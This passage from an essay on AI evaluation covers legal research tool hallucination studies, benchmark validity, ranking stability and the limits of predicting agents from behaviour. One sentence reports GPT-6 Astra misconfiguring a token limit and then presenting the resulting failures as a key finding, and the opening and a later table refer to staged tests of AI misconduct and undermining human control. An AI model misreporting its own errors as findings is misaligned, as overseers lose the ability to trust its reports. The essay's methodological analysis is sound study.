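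Jurkovic and colleagues accepted the low rating mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That reason will weaken as models become more capable, and staged tests are not yet good enough to replace it. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She adds that when a company reports a better score on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training made the model safer or taught it to do well on the benchmark.

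## Legal research tools and the step from test scores to real work

A lawyer who uses AI for research needs the cases it cites to exist and to support its claims about them. In 2023 a New York lawyer faced sanctions for filing a brief with cases that ChatGPT had made up. Legal database companies then offered their own AI tools as a safe alternative. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought, wrote that its tool "does not make up facts".

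The companies published no test results to support this. They relied on the tools' use of retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database for documents relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. The companies reasoned that a model working from real cases and statutes has no need to invent any.

### A test of the advertised claim

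Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of these tools on 202 legal questions in the spring of 2024. They registered the questions publicly beforehand, so they couldn't keep only the ones that made the tools fail. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exams. Another 70 were about law that had changed or that differs between courts, 30 were about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

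Legal experts graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim. It counted as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave a correct answer without citations, and as accurate if it was correct and properly supported.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
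| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

With 202 questions, the 95% Wilson interval is about 12% to 23% for the 17% hallucination rate of Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, and 27% to 40% for Westlaw's 33%. The two tools with the same rate are not equally trustworthy. Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, and it often had no answer. Among complete answers, about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's contained hallucinations, compared with nearly half for each of the other two tools.

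Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a single false statement is enough to fail an answer. If Lexis+ AI wrote 350-word answers with the same number of errors per word, its hallucination rate would be about 26%, so length could explain roughly half of the gap between the two tools.

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a database. That comparison may overstate the tools' advantage, because the researchers' prompt told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. Grading also introduced error. When a fourth evaluator regraded 48 of the answers without seeing the original grades, the new grades matched the originals on 85% of them.

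The study refutes the advertising, because a few clear hallucinations are enough to disprove a promise of none. It doesn't show that working lawyers got false answers 17% of the time, because the questions were meant to be challenging and only the companies know what lawyers usually ask. Magesh and colleagues say they did not intend to make such an estimate. The figures are also a poor guide to current products, since LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the researchers tested the old one.

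### What counts as a hallucination

LexisNexis's promise of "hallucination-free" citations may have been true in a narrow sense, if the term covers only cases that don't exist. When someone asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it gave a working link to a real case by a different judge. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet this standard by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer.

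A test that counted broken links could support a precise claim about links, but it would lack construct validity as a measure of whether the cited case supports the argument, which is what a lawyer wants to know. A real case that doesn't support the argument is harder to catch than an invented one because someone has to read it. In one answer, Lexis+ AI presented a rule about searching cars as good law and linked to the decision that had overturned it.

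The researchers' own definition is also incomplete because it counts partly correct answers as correct. An answer that said nothing false but omitted the most important case could therefore count as accurate.

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that vague or disputed concepts are common in AI testing. Most of the articles they reviewed also compared results without any uncertainty estimate, but that is a separate fault. Error bars would show how precise a score is, but if the ability being tested is undefined, it would still be unclear what the score measures.

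Agreement between tests doesn't establish what they measure either. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes a study in which Jung and colleagues gave language models questionnaires designed for people. Models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism, with a rank correlation of 0.47, as theories about people predict. But for both traits, the models' ranking by behaviour in matched practical tasks tended to be the reverse of their questionnaire ranking.

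### Stating the inference and its conditions

Researchers in educational testing have dealt with such problems for decades. Some treat validity as a property of the test, which is valid if the trait it is meant to measure causes differences in the scores. Michael Kane, an expert on educational measurement, instead treats validity as a property of a particular interpretation or use of the scores. For example, a driving test can support the claim that someone is fit to drive a car but not that they can drive a lorry.

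Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt Kane's approach to machine learning as a four-step process. The researcher states the intended inference, lists the conditions under which it would hold, gathers evidence for and against each condition, and narrows the inference to fit the evidence. They consider the two views of validity compatible because the first concerns what validity is and the second concerns how to establish it.

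The legal tools' answers were supposed to be reliable because they were based on an authoritative database. This requires at least that the search finds the right documents, that those documents are good law for the question, and that the model interprets them correctly. Magesh and colleagues compared the hallucinated answers with the documents each tool had retrieved and estimated how often each condition had failed. An answer could fail more than one condition.

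| Condition that failed | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search found the right documents | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The documents applied to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned correctly from them | 28% | 61% | 49% |

The percentages are shares of each tool's hallucinated answers. Using real documents doesn't guarantee any of the three conditions. The real documents in a legal database include overruled decisions, losing arguments and rules from other jurisdictions. Listing the conditions also shows where each tool most needs work. Lexis+ AI most needed to improve its search, while Westlaw's tool often found relevant cases but misread them, sometimes reporting the opposite of what the court had decided.

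A benchmark score supports a claim about the broader task it represents only if the scoring rule reflects success at that task. ImageNet's rule counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a model's five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that for a photograph of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" would get full marks. Testing on more photographs would not fix this. Basing a decision on a score also requires a decision rule that reflects the costs and benefits, treats groups fairly and avoids harmful side effects on the wider system.

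Freiesleben and Zezulka's study of the contest to predict teenagers' lives shows how to narrow an inference. All 160 submitted models did badly. The best score for any outcome was 0.23, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The data covered only 4,242 families, with nearly 13,000 variables, and interviews later turned up important influences that the survey had missed. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore conclude only that predictions from the kind of data usually available are likely to be poor, especially for young and marginalised people. Some people had drawn the broader conclusion that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable.

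### Two sound results that don't connect

A claim about real work usually depends on several inferences, often with evidence from different organisations. A developer tests the model, a software company builds a product on it, and a customer checks the product's output. Reynolds argues that each of these steps can be well supported even if one does not lead to the next.

In one example, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and lawyers reviewing memos from a research tool catch 99% of the fabricated citations. The first figure doesn't measure how often the tool's memos start out wrong, and the second covers only one kind of error. Multiplying the 10% error rate by the 1% miss rate therefore doesn't show that only one finished memo in 1,000 would be wrong.

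Suppose the tool's search misses a controlling case, one that the court would have to follow, on 20% of requests. The remaining citations are real, so nothing in the memo shows that a case is missing, and the review procedure doesn't include a fresh search. Then 200 finished memos in 1,000 have a serious defect. Both original figures are still correct, but neither study measured omissions. The benchmark supplied the texts, so it didn't test the search, and the review study counted only fabricated citations.

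The 62% of Ask Practical Law AI's answers that were incomplete only loosely resemble this failure, though Reynolds sees them as a real instance of it. A lawyer can see when a tool has refused to answer or given no citation, but an omitted case is dangerous because nobody can see that it is missing. The hallucination study did not measure such omissions.

Two results connect only if the second starts from what the first established. Reynolds asks evaluators to compare five things between them: the system, the cases, the operating conditions, the outcome and the period. A bare model and a product built on it are different systems, and "legal tasks" can mean exam questions in one study and clients' requests in another. If any of the five differs, the evaluator needs further evidence to connect the results.

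Even if all five match, the results may not combine. Let *B* be a system's benchmark score, *D* whether a draft has a defect, and *Z* whether the final memo has one. Then

$$P(Z \mid B) = \sum_{d} P(Z \mid D = d,\, B)\; P(D = d \mid B)$$

A study of drafts can show how often systems with a given benchmark score produce defects. To estimate how often defects remain after review, we also need to know how often review misses them for systems with that score. A typical review study gives only the average over all systems. Using that average is safe if, once we know whether a draft is defective, the benchmark score doesn't help predict whether review will succeed. Statisticians call this conditional independence.

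Suppose reviewers check 100 drafts from each of two systems. Most of the better system's defects are omissions, which are hard to spot, while all of the weaker system's defects are fabricated citations, which are easy to spot.

| | High-scoring system | Low-scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a defect | 10 | 40 |
| Defects that reviewers caught | 5 | 40 |
| Defective final memos predicted from the average catch rate | 1 | 4 |
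| Actual defective final memos | 5 | 0 |

Reviewers caught 45 of the 50 defects, an average catch rate of 90%. If we applied that rate to both systems, we would predict that the high-scoring one will produce better final memos, but it produces worse ones. The benchmark score, the defect counts and the 90% are all accurate, and both studies used the same drafts.

Reynolds accepts the objection that "defect" was too broad a category and that recording omissions and fabrications separately would have exposed the mismatch, and treats this as a way to repair the analysis. The repair works only if someone suspects that the type of defect matters and the original study kept enough detail to separate the types. It is impossible if a developer publishes only an average score.

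Reynolds accepts that his approach fills no gap in Kane's theory, which already requires support for every assumption in an argument. He quotes Kane's remark that "a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link", and replies that the remark assumes the links form a chain. When separate organisations produce the evidence and somebody else assembles it later, the first thing to check is whether the links do form a chain, and his list of comparisons is a procedure for checking this.

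This claim is modest and reasonable. In the memo example, an evaluator looking for the weakest link would focus on the 90% figure, but the real problem is something neither study measured. It is unknown whether the procedure improves decisions in practice. The legal example is invented, and Reynolds says the method still needs a trial in which evaluators work with and without it.

### Testing the work directly

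A law firm can avoid most of these inferences by testing the finished work. Reynolds outlines such a study for a fictional Ontario firm that wants a research tool for two kinds of employment question: whether a termination clause is enforceable, and how much notice an employee is due. The firm takes 200 past requests of each kind. Two lawyers independently list the controlling authorities for each request before anyone sees the tool's memo, and other people score the memos before and after review. The firm decides in advance to accept a defect rate of up to 3% in reviewed memos, but no citations that can't be traced to a source.

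In the invented results, one of the 200 termination-clause memos still has a defect after review. The one-sided 95% upper limit on the defect rate is 2.35%, so the tool passes for those requests. For notice periods, 18 of 200 memos have defects and the lower limit is 5.9%, so the tool fails. When the researchers add irrelevant cases to the search results for the termination-clause requests, two memos have defects. The upper limit is then 3.11%, so the result is inconclusive.

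The firm can act on these results without knowing whether the underlying model "has legal reasoning". But the study doesn't confirm the developer's benchmark. It covers only one system, with one benchmark score, so the score can't explain why some requests go wrong and others don't. Checking whether benchmark scores predict defects would require running the same set of requests through several different systems.

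The full design requires 1,600 assessments, because the tool writes two memos for each of 400 requests and scorers assess each memo twice. A firm interested in one type of request could run a smaller test, but even if it found no defects, it would need 99 requests to get the upper limit on the defect rate below 3%. The result would apply only to that office, type of request, review procedure and version of the tool. A new model or database index would require at least some retesting, and model developers now release new versions every few weeks.

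Epoch AI has tried something similar on its own staff's work. Its *How close is AI to taking my job* argued for giving models the tasks people really do and judging the results subjectively, as a manager would. In October 2026 the group tested six models on 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders marked the output against a rubric of what Epoch AI expects from an employee.

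The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the rubric on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, since the models may have met the easier requirements. The work on every task would have gone back for revision if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then reported the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. The same set-up error has distorted published benchmark scores.

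GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 nearly tie on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single number. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the November round, which used Epoch AI's own work, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task.

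A tie on an index can hide large differences, because strength in one subject makes up for weakness in another. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the scores of the two models' predecessors. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 166 to 164 overall and set a record in maths, but trailed 164 to 167 in software engineering. An employer who mostly needs one of these skills should look at the score for that skill instead of the total.

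The 17-point gap calls for caution because the test was small. If the November round had 11 tasks, as October's did, the gap would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if its standard deviation across tasks was below about 25 points. The finding that no model met the standard on any task also depends partly on which tasks were kept, since Hong and colleagues had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt.

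Another test based on professional work ranks the two models in the opposite order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, chip design and finance, although it found the model weak at software engineering. The two results are compatible because the tests cover different work and have different graders. But neither ranking can represent "real work" in general, and a bank, for example, would have little reason to prefer Epoch AI's.

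The scoring rule matters as much as the choice of tasks. The Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, counts a project as completed only if human judges consider the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent completed 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and the Center for AI Safety's later update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, reported 15.8%. If Epoch AI had counted only tasks that fully met its standard, every model in the November round would have scored zero. The 65% is more informative for an employer who wants drafts for staff to correct, and the zero is more informative for one who wants to hand over the task entirely.

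## Whether the regularities are exact, approximate or conditional

Claude Fable 5.2 ranked above GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch AI's tasks but below it on another set of professional tasks. Expecting either order to hold on a third set assumes a regularity, and researchers disagree about what kind of regularities AI systems have. The earlier cases provide some evidence, because in most of them someone changed one thing and could observe what else changed.

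| What changed | What moved | What roughly held |
|---|---|---|
| New school maths problems instead of GSM8K's | Scores, by up to 8 points | The order of models more than 12 points apart |
| The scaffold on SWE-bench Verified | Scores, by up to 29 points | Only the very largest gaps between models |
| METR's set of tasks | GPT-5's time horizon, by 55% | Exponential growth, though the doubling time fell by a fifth |
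| The wording of staged scenarios | Rates of misconduct | The direction of some effects, such as more misconduct when goals conflict |
| The run | Individual answers | Average scores |

People draw four conclusions from results like these: that only the score itself is exact, that rankings are more stable than scores, that behaviour follows loose but predictive tendencies, and that a generalisation means little without stated conditions.

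### The score as a record

On the most cautious view, a score is exact only as a description of one test in one set-up. People act on this view more than they argue for it. Vals AI names the scaffold behind its scores, and the SWE-bench team warns against comparing results from two versions of the same scaffold. Reynolds comes close to stating it when he writes that a score records only the benchmark responses, but he thinks scores can support wider claims if someone supplies the evidence.

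This view is strong because nothing can overturn the record. GPT-5 solved 345 of 500 tasks in Vals AI's environment, whatever it does elsewhere. Sometimes such a record is enough. A developer who reruns a fixed test after every software update to check that nothing has broken doesn't need the test to represent anything else.

A benchmark's ranking depends on its scoring formula. *SlopBench* (2026) ranks 18 models by how repetitive their writing is, using a weighted combination of measures. It also tests 500 other sets of weights. Mistral Large stayed worst in 97% of them and Kimi K2.6 stayed best in 58%, but none reproduced the full order. Whether a model is "third best" on this test therefore depends partly on the choice of weights.

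The bigger difficulty is that few people want only a record of past results. Someone who uses a score to choose a model is predicting how it will behave, and the cautious view doesn't help them decide which predictions are reasonable.

### Hardt's case for rankings

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, thinks predictions about which model is better are often reasonable even when predictions about scores are not. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians advised locking test sets away, but researchers put them on the internet and competed on them for years, and the field still advanced. Hardt attributes this to benchmark rankings, which he says hold in other settings even though the scores do not.

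The early evidence came from rebuilt test sets. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht and colleagues, 2019) tested models on new ImageNet pictures and reported lower scores but the same order of models. The result was similar on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, where accuracy fell by 3% to 15%. The size of the drop depended on how the researchers chose the pictures. On one version of the new ImageNet set, the 13 best models lost only 0.5 to 1.0 points when any of five guesses could count as correct, and none of them moved more than one place in the ranking.

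This was a fairly gentle test, because the new ImageNet pictures came from the same website and showed the same kinds of object, and the models had all trained on ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) set out to remove these similarities with *ImageNot*, a dataset of the same size as ImageNet, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 pictures each, but no classes that overlap with ImageNet's. A program picked the pictures from a huge web collection by comparing captions with dictionary definitions, and nobody checked the labels. The pictures differ enough from ImageNet's that a classifier could tell which dataset a picture came from 97% of the time.

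Salaudeen and Hardt then took nine image-recognition models, from AlexNet (2012) to recent designs, and trained each from scratch on the new data. They gave every model the same tuning budget, so they couldn't keep adjusting one until it ranked where they expected. The nine ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet.

The designs kept nearly the same relative accuracy, as well as the same order. AlexNet scored 57% on ImageNet and about 40% on ImageNot, while the best design scored 85% and about 60%, so it was right about one and a half times as often as AlexNet on both datasets. When the accuracy ratios to AlexNet for all nine designs on one dataset are plotted against those on the other, they fall nearly on a straight line, with a slope of 1.01 and a correlation of 0.99.

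A simple model shows how an order can survive when scores don't. Suppose that moving to a new test changes model *i*'s score by

$$\text{new}_i = \text{old}_i - c + e_i$$

where *c* is a drop that every model shares and *eᵢ* is a change peculiar to that model. Comparing two models cancels *c*, however large it is, so only the individual changes can reverse their order. If these are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, two models that start 2 points apart will swap places 24% of the time, and two that start 6 points apart will swap less than 2% of the time. (On ImageNot the scores shrank by a common factor rather than a common amount, which also preserves the order.) Rankings should therefore be dependable when gaps are large compared with the individual changes, and *c* has no bearing on it.

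The nine designs were milestones, and most of the gaps between them were large. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained designs of similar accuracy on CIFAR-10, many of the best ones had overlapping error bars. Salaudeen and Hardt also limit their claim to progress in designing models, and warn against assuming that it extends to measuring what a particular model can do.

ImageNet scores were a less reliable guide to performance on pictures collected for practical purposes. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) took 19 models trained on ImageNet and trained them further on six tasks, such as detecting eye disease and identifying animals caught by motion-triggered cameras. Across all the models, a better ImageNet score usually went with better results. But among models above 70% on ImageNet, an extra ten points there went with an extra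 half a point or less on four of the six tasks.

A ceiling doesn't fully explain this, because varying the training pictures more and adding data significantly improved results on the eye-disease task, while the newer designs did not. Fang and colleagues point out that earlier studies with stable results had mostly used pictures scraped from the web. ImageNot's pictures also came from the web, so although its classes and labels were new, its source was less different than it could have been.

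### Language models and the crammed exam

Hardt doesn't think the stability of the ImageNet years carries over to language models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he considers benchmarks fundamentally broken, though fixable. One cause, according to his essay, is that language models learn from vast amounts of web text, so outsiders can't know how much each has trained for a given kind of test. A worse model may score higher because it had more of that training.

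Another cause is that people now rank models on many tasks, which makes the order depend on things that should be irrelevant, such as which other models are included. Suppose a ranking uses each model's average place over three tasks. Model A beats B on two tasks and loses to it on the third, so A averages 1.33, B averages 1.67, and A leads. Then two weak models join. They finish behind both A and B on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third, where A drops to fourth place. A now averages 2 and B still averages 1.67, so B leads, although neither model has changed.

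The ranking of language models within one test can still be quite stable. When *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark of materials research, redrew its problems at random 10,000 times, GPT-6 Astra came first among five general-purpose models in 97% of the draws. But redrawing checks only for luck in which problems were included, so it can't show how the models would compare on a different kind of test. Two Qwen models scored 94.8% and 94.9% on MaScQA, another materials test, but differed by 18.7 points on *FrontierMat*.

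To compare whole rankings, researchers often use a number called Kendall's τ. It looks at every pair of models and subtracts the share that the two rankings put in opposite orders from the share they put in the same order. Without ties,

$$\text{share of pairs in the same order} = \frac{1 + \tau}{2}$$

Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and unrelated ones have a τ of about 0.

Changing only the prompt can reverse the order of a fair number of pairs of models. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ranked 15 models at summarising legal documents under three different prompts. The average τ was 0.683, so roughly 17 of the 105 pairs swapped. A more specific prompt raised scores across the board, much like the shared change *c* above. The best and worst groups stayed apart while models in the middle changed places, and *MÖVE* recommends reading the ranking as broad tiers.

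Changing the benchmark reverses the order of more pairs of models. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 freely downloadable models on 24 benchmarks. The average τ between two benchmarks was 0.52, which means they disagreed about the order of nearly one pair of models in four. Similar subject matter didn't increase agreement much. The two maths benchmarks had a τ of 0.55.

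Their remedy was to train every model on up to 50,000 examples from a benchmark, using the same procedure for all, before testing it on questions from that benchmark that were held back from training. Repeating this for each benchmark produced 1,464 separately trained models. The average τ rose to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the maths pair, τ reached 0.84.

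Extra training could have created this agreement rather than revealed it, so Zhang and colleagues also ranked the models before any extra training, by how well they predicted ordinary text from 2025 that none of them could have seen. For base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, this ranking agreed well with the later benchmark rankings (average τ of 0.78), which is good evidence of a real difference between the models. For models trained to follow instructions, the kind people chat with, the average τ was only 0.51.

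Rankings of models after extra training mostly do not describe the models people use. Someone who opens a chatbot gets the model as its developer released it, and a ranking of specially trained copies may put a different model first. If the user's work resembles the test, a model trained heavily for it may be the better choice. Zhang and colleagues call what they measure "potential" and say that ordinary testing remains the right guide to whether a model is ready for use. Their ranking is useful to a company that plans to train a model further on its own data, if the developer allows it, which some commercial developers do not.

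It is also unclear how much the rise in agreement helps with close decisions. The 61 models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. After the extra training, a single number per model accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and that number was higher for models trained with more computing power. Much of the agreement may therefore come from large models outperforming small ones at everything. A τ of 0.76 still leaves 12% of model pairs in opposite orders, and these are probably mostly models of similar quality, which buyers find hard to choose between.

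### Tendencies that predict new choices

Predictions of behaviour could be good without exact scores or exact rankings. Linguists have long had a version of this argument. In *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025) object to tests that mark a language model wrong whenever it breaks a strict rule, because people break such rules all the time. For example, a rule might say that "green" describes things that are green in colour, but green tea is closer to yellow and a green light means permission to go.

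Weissweiler and colleagues describe a case in which researchers marked models' judgements of sentences against a key that labelled each one acceptable or unacceptable, and the models did poorly. Another team then compared graded scores from the models with people's own judgements of the same sentences and found a strong correlation. The strict rule came from the answer key, and people's judgements didn't follow it either. Weissweiler and colleagues accept that maths, logic and programming do have strict rules, so their argument doesn't apply to a model that gets a sum wrong when the names in the question change.

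*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that loose tendencies can predict a language model's choices. Nine models were given 500 cases in each of three domains. They had to judge whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which version of a social-science experiment would produce the higher average result. The models answered 16 questions about each case, giving a likelihood for some and a decision for others.

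Many of the decisions were the same problem in different words. One prompt gave the rule that the patient should be screened if the probability of disease was at least 10%. Another rated missing a case as nine times as bad as an unnecessary screening. A third offered a bet that won nine points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. Someone who wants the best average result should screen or take the bet whenever the probability exceeds 10%.

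Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all of a model's answers on a case with one number *z* between 0 and 1, which they interpret as how strongly the model believes the thing is true. They don't claim that the model contains such a number or has beliefs in a deeper sense. If *t* is the threshold in the prompt, the probability *P* that the model acts is

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha + \beta\left(\ln\frac{z}{1-z} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}\right)$$

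*α* measures a general readiness to act, and *β* measures how sharply the choice depends on the belief. Suppose *z* is 20%, *t* is 10% and *α* is zero. The model should act, and the formula gives a 69% probability that it does if *β* is 1 and 92% if *β* is 3. As *β* grows without limit, this tendency approaches an exact rule, under which the model always acts above the threshold and never below it. Stronger models came closer to this rule.

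To see whether the tendency carried over, the researchers estimated *α* and *β* from two of the three wordings and predicted choices under the third. They did the same with domains, then changed both at once. For the most capable models, the pooled R² was about 0.6 to 0.8. An R² of 0.7 means the squared errors of the predictions were 30% as large as those from always guessing the average. Predictions for weaker models got much worse when the setting changed. Some of those models were more reluctant to act when the prompt described the decision as a bet, an effect that was largely absent in the strongest models.

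These results are impressive, but less carried over than it may seem. For every new case, the researchers first estimated *z* from the model's answers to other questions about that same case. They could then predict, for example, whether a model that suspected a Werewolf player would vote against that player, but they couldn't predict from the kidney cases whom it would suspect. In practice, an observer can get most of this predictive power by asking the model for a single probability, which for the best models was over 90% as predictive as all the other answers combined.

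A model's belief can also change between runs. Smolin and Wilder had two models, neither among the strongest, reason about the same case several times and state a probability each time. About half of the variation in these probabilities came from differences in the reasoning the model wrote before stating them. A prediction based on one conversation may therefore be less accurate in the next.

Every decision in the study was a single choice about a yes-or-no question, and most of the prompts stated the stakes in numbers. The newest models tested were two versions of GPT-5.6. A staged blackmail scene has many steps, several possible motives and no stated odds, so the study gives little reason to expect an R² of 0.7 there.

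### Other things being equal

Perhaps each of these regularities is reliable only under certain conditions. Philosophers call such generalisations *ceteris paribus* laws, from the Latin for "other things being equal". A standard example is that people buy less of something when its price rises. If incomes rise at the same time, people may buy more of it, but economists don't usually take this to refute the law.

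The phrase "other things being equal" can mean two different things. Sometimes it means that other factors are held fixed, as when an evaluator compares two models with the same scaffold. At other times it means that nothing interferes, as when someone expects an agent to finish a two-hour job provided that it has the right permissions. An old objection applies to laws qualified in either sense. Without the qualification, the law is false, but if the qualification just means "unless something goes wrong", the law is empty because no result could count against it.

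The usual remedy is to require independent evidence for each excuse for a poor result. If a model scores badly and its developer blames the scaffold, the transcripts should show failed tool calls, or a different scaffold should raise the score. If evaluators accept excuses that nobody can check, no poor score can count against the original claim.

People can also disagree about which conditions to hold equal. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSWE-preview was level with Devstral-2 when both used one scaffold and far behind when both used another. Each comparison held the scaffold fixed, but readers need to know which scaffold they will use to tell which comparison applies to them.

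A deeper problem is that a set of results doesn't determine which generalisation to draw from it. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this with emeralds. Every emerald examined so far is green. He defined "grue" to cover things examined before some future date that are green, and things first examined after it that are blue. The emeralds examined so far are therefore all grue too. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but they imply different colours for emeralds first examined after the date.

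Reynolds applies this to benchmarks. If a model answers legal questions well when the test supplies the relevant texts, every score can fit three descriptions: "it is good at legal reasoning", "it is good at answering questions about a text in front of it" and "it recognises patterns in questions from familiar sources". These descriptions can still imply different performance on a client's request that requires finding the law first, and more test questions of the same kind won't show which description is right.

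Reynolds adds that contamination has produced something very close to a description with a date in it, although evaluators don't literally invent such descriptions. GPT-4's results on older Codeforces problems fitted both "it solves easy programming problems" and "it solves easy programming problems posted before 5 September 2021". The second turned out to be the better description, even though it sounds as contrived as "grue".

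Goodman's answer was to prefer descriptions with a long record of successful use in predictions. For GPT-4, that rule would have favoured the wrong description. Knowledge of how language models learn separated the two, because it gave Narayanan and Kapoor a reason to test problems from before and after a particular date. Reynolds doesn't rely on a single criterion either. He recommends using background knowledge, sampling the cases one cares about, varying features that might matter, and repeating the study with new templates, systems or sites.

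### What behaviour alone can guarantee

Goodman's riddle doesn't show how much the choice of description matters for a particular prediction. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work this out exactly for a certain kind of agent. They treat the agent as if it had an internal model of what causes what, and chose the option with the highest average payoff according to that model. They also assume that the model correctly predicts the effect of every option in the environment where people have observed the agent. The observer sees the agent's choices, the circumstances and the payoffs, but not its internal model.

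The paper's example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Of the patients it has seen, 40% had good blood pressure. For those patients, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 2 worked half the time. A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who all take a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. Which treatment will the AI choose for them?

The observed data only show what happens to patients whose blood pressure is naturally good. These patients may differ in other ways, such as fitness, from those who need a drug for it, so Treatment 1, the obvious guess, may be wrong for the second group. The data are consistent with anything the AI might predict about how that group, the other 60%, would respond once the drug had changed their blood pressure.

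That gives a simple bound. Let *p* be the share of observed cases in which the new condition already held, let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the average payoffs of the two options in those cases, and let payoffs run from 0 to 1. In the remaining share, 1 − *p*, the difference between the payoffs could be anything from −1 to 1. The AI's preference for option 1 over option 2, measured as the difference in average payoff it expects, must then satisfy

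$$p(s_1 - s_2) - (1 - p) \;\le\; \text{preference} \;\le\; p(s_1 - s_2) + (1 - p)$$

An observer can be sure that the AI will choose option 1 only if the lower limit is above zero. In the medical example, *p* is 0.4 and the payoffs differ by 0.5, so the limits are 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The lower limit is below zero, so the AI could prefer either treatment. The table shows how the limits would change if more of the observed patients had had good blood pressure.

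| Share of observed cases with the new condition | Lowest possible preference | Highest possible preference | Choice certain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.4 | 0.8 | No |
| 60% | −0.1 | 0.7 | No |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.6 | Yes, treatment 1 |

The payoffs can't differ by more than 1, so in this simple case an observer can't rule out either option unless the new condition held in more than half of the observed cases. This requirement is hard to meet in safety testing, where the worrying conditions are often rare.

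Bellot and colleagues prove that their limits can't be improved without further assumptions. Whenever the inequality fails to settle the choice, there are two internal models that fit all the observed behaviour but lead to opposite choices. If the observer and the AI know that something about blood pressure will be different but not what, observed behaviour gives no information about the preference, which could be anywhere from −1 to 1.

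Relaxing the assumptions widens the range. If the AI's predictions in the familiar environment may be off by a total of ten percentage points, the limits in the medical example become −0.55 and 0.88. Observing the AI in more environments or knowing more about what causes what can narrow the range.

The result shows that confidence in a prediction about new conditions has to come partly from something other than past behaviour, such as knowledge of how the system works or an assumption that it will treat similar cases alike. It doesn't show that agents are unpredictable in practice, because it allows for every internal model that fits the observations, including very strange ones, and real systems may be far more regular.

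### Which disagreements are real

Smolin and Wilder's successful predictions are compatible with the limits that Bellot and colleagues prove, because success in three domains is evidence about what usually happens, while a bound covers the worst case. A company can use predictions with an R² of 0.7 to estimate how a model will usually handle screening decisions, but a developer can't use them to rule out a dangerous action, because that action may be among the cases the predictions get wrong.

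The dispute over GSM-Symbolic, by contrast, does involve a conflict between exact rules and tendencies. The critics treated each answer as a weighted coin toss, and the Apple team rejected that assumption. Repeated runs can help to show which view is right, and the answer seems to depend on the model. GPT-6.2 Astra fails consistently on a few prompts in *Humanity's First Exam*, which looks like a rule with fixed exceptions, while the erratic GPT-6 Luna is better described by a success rate.

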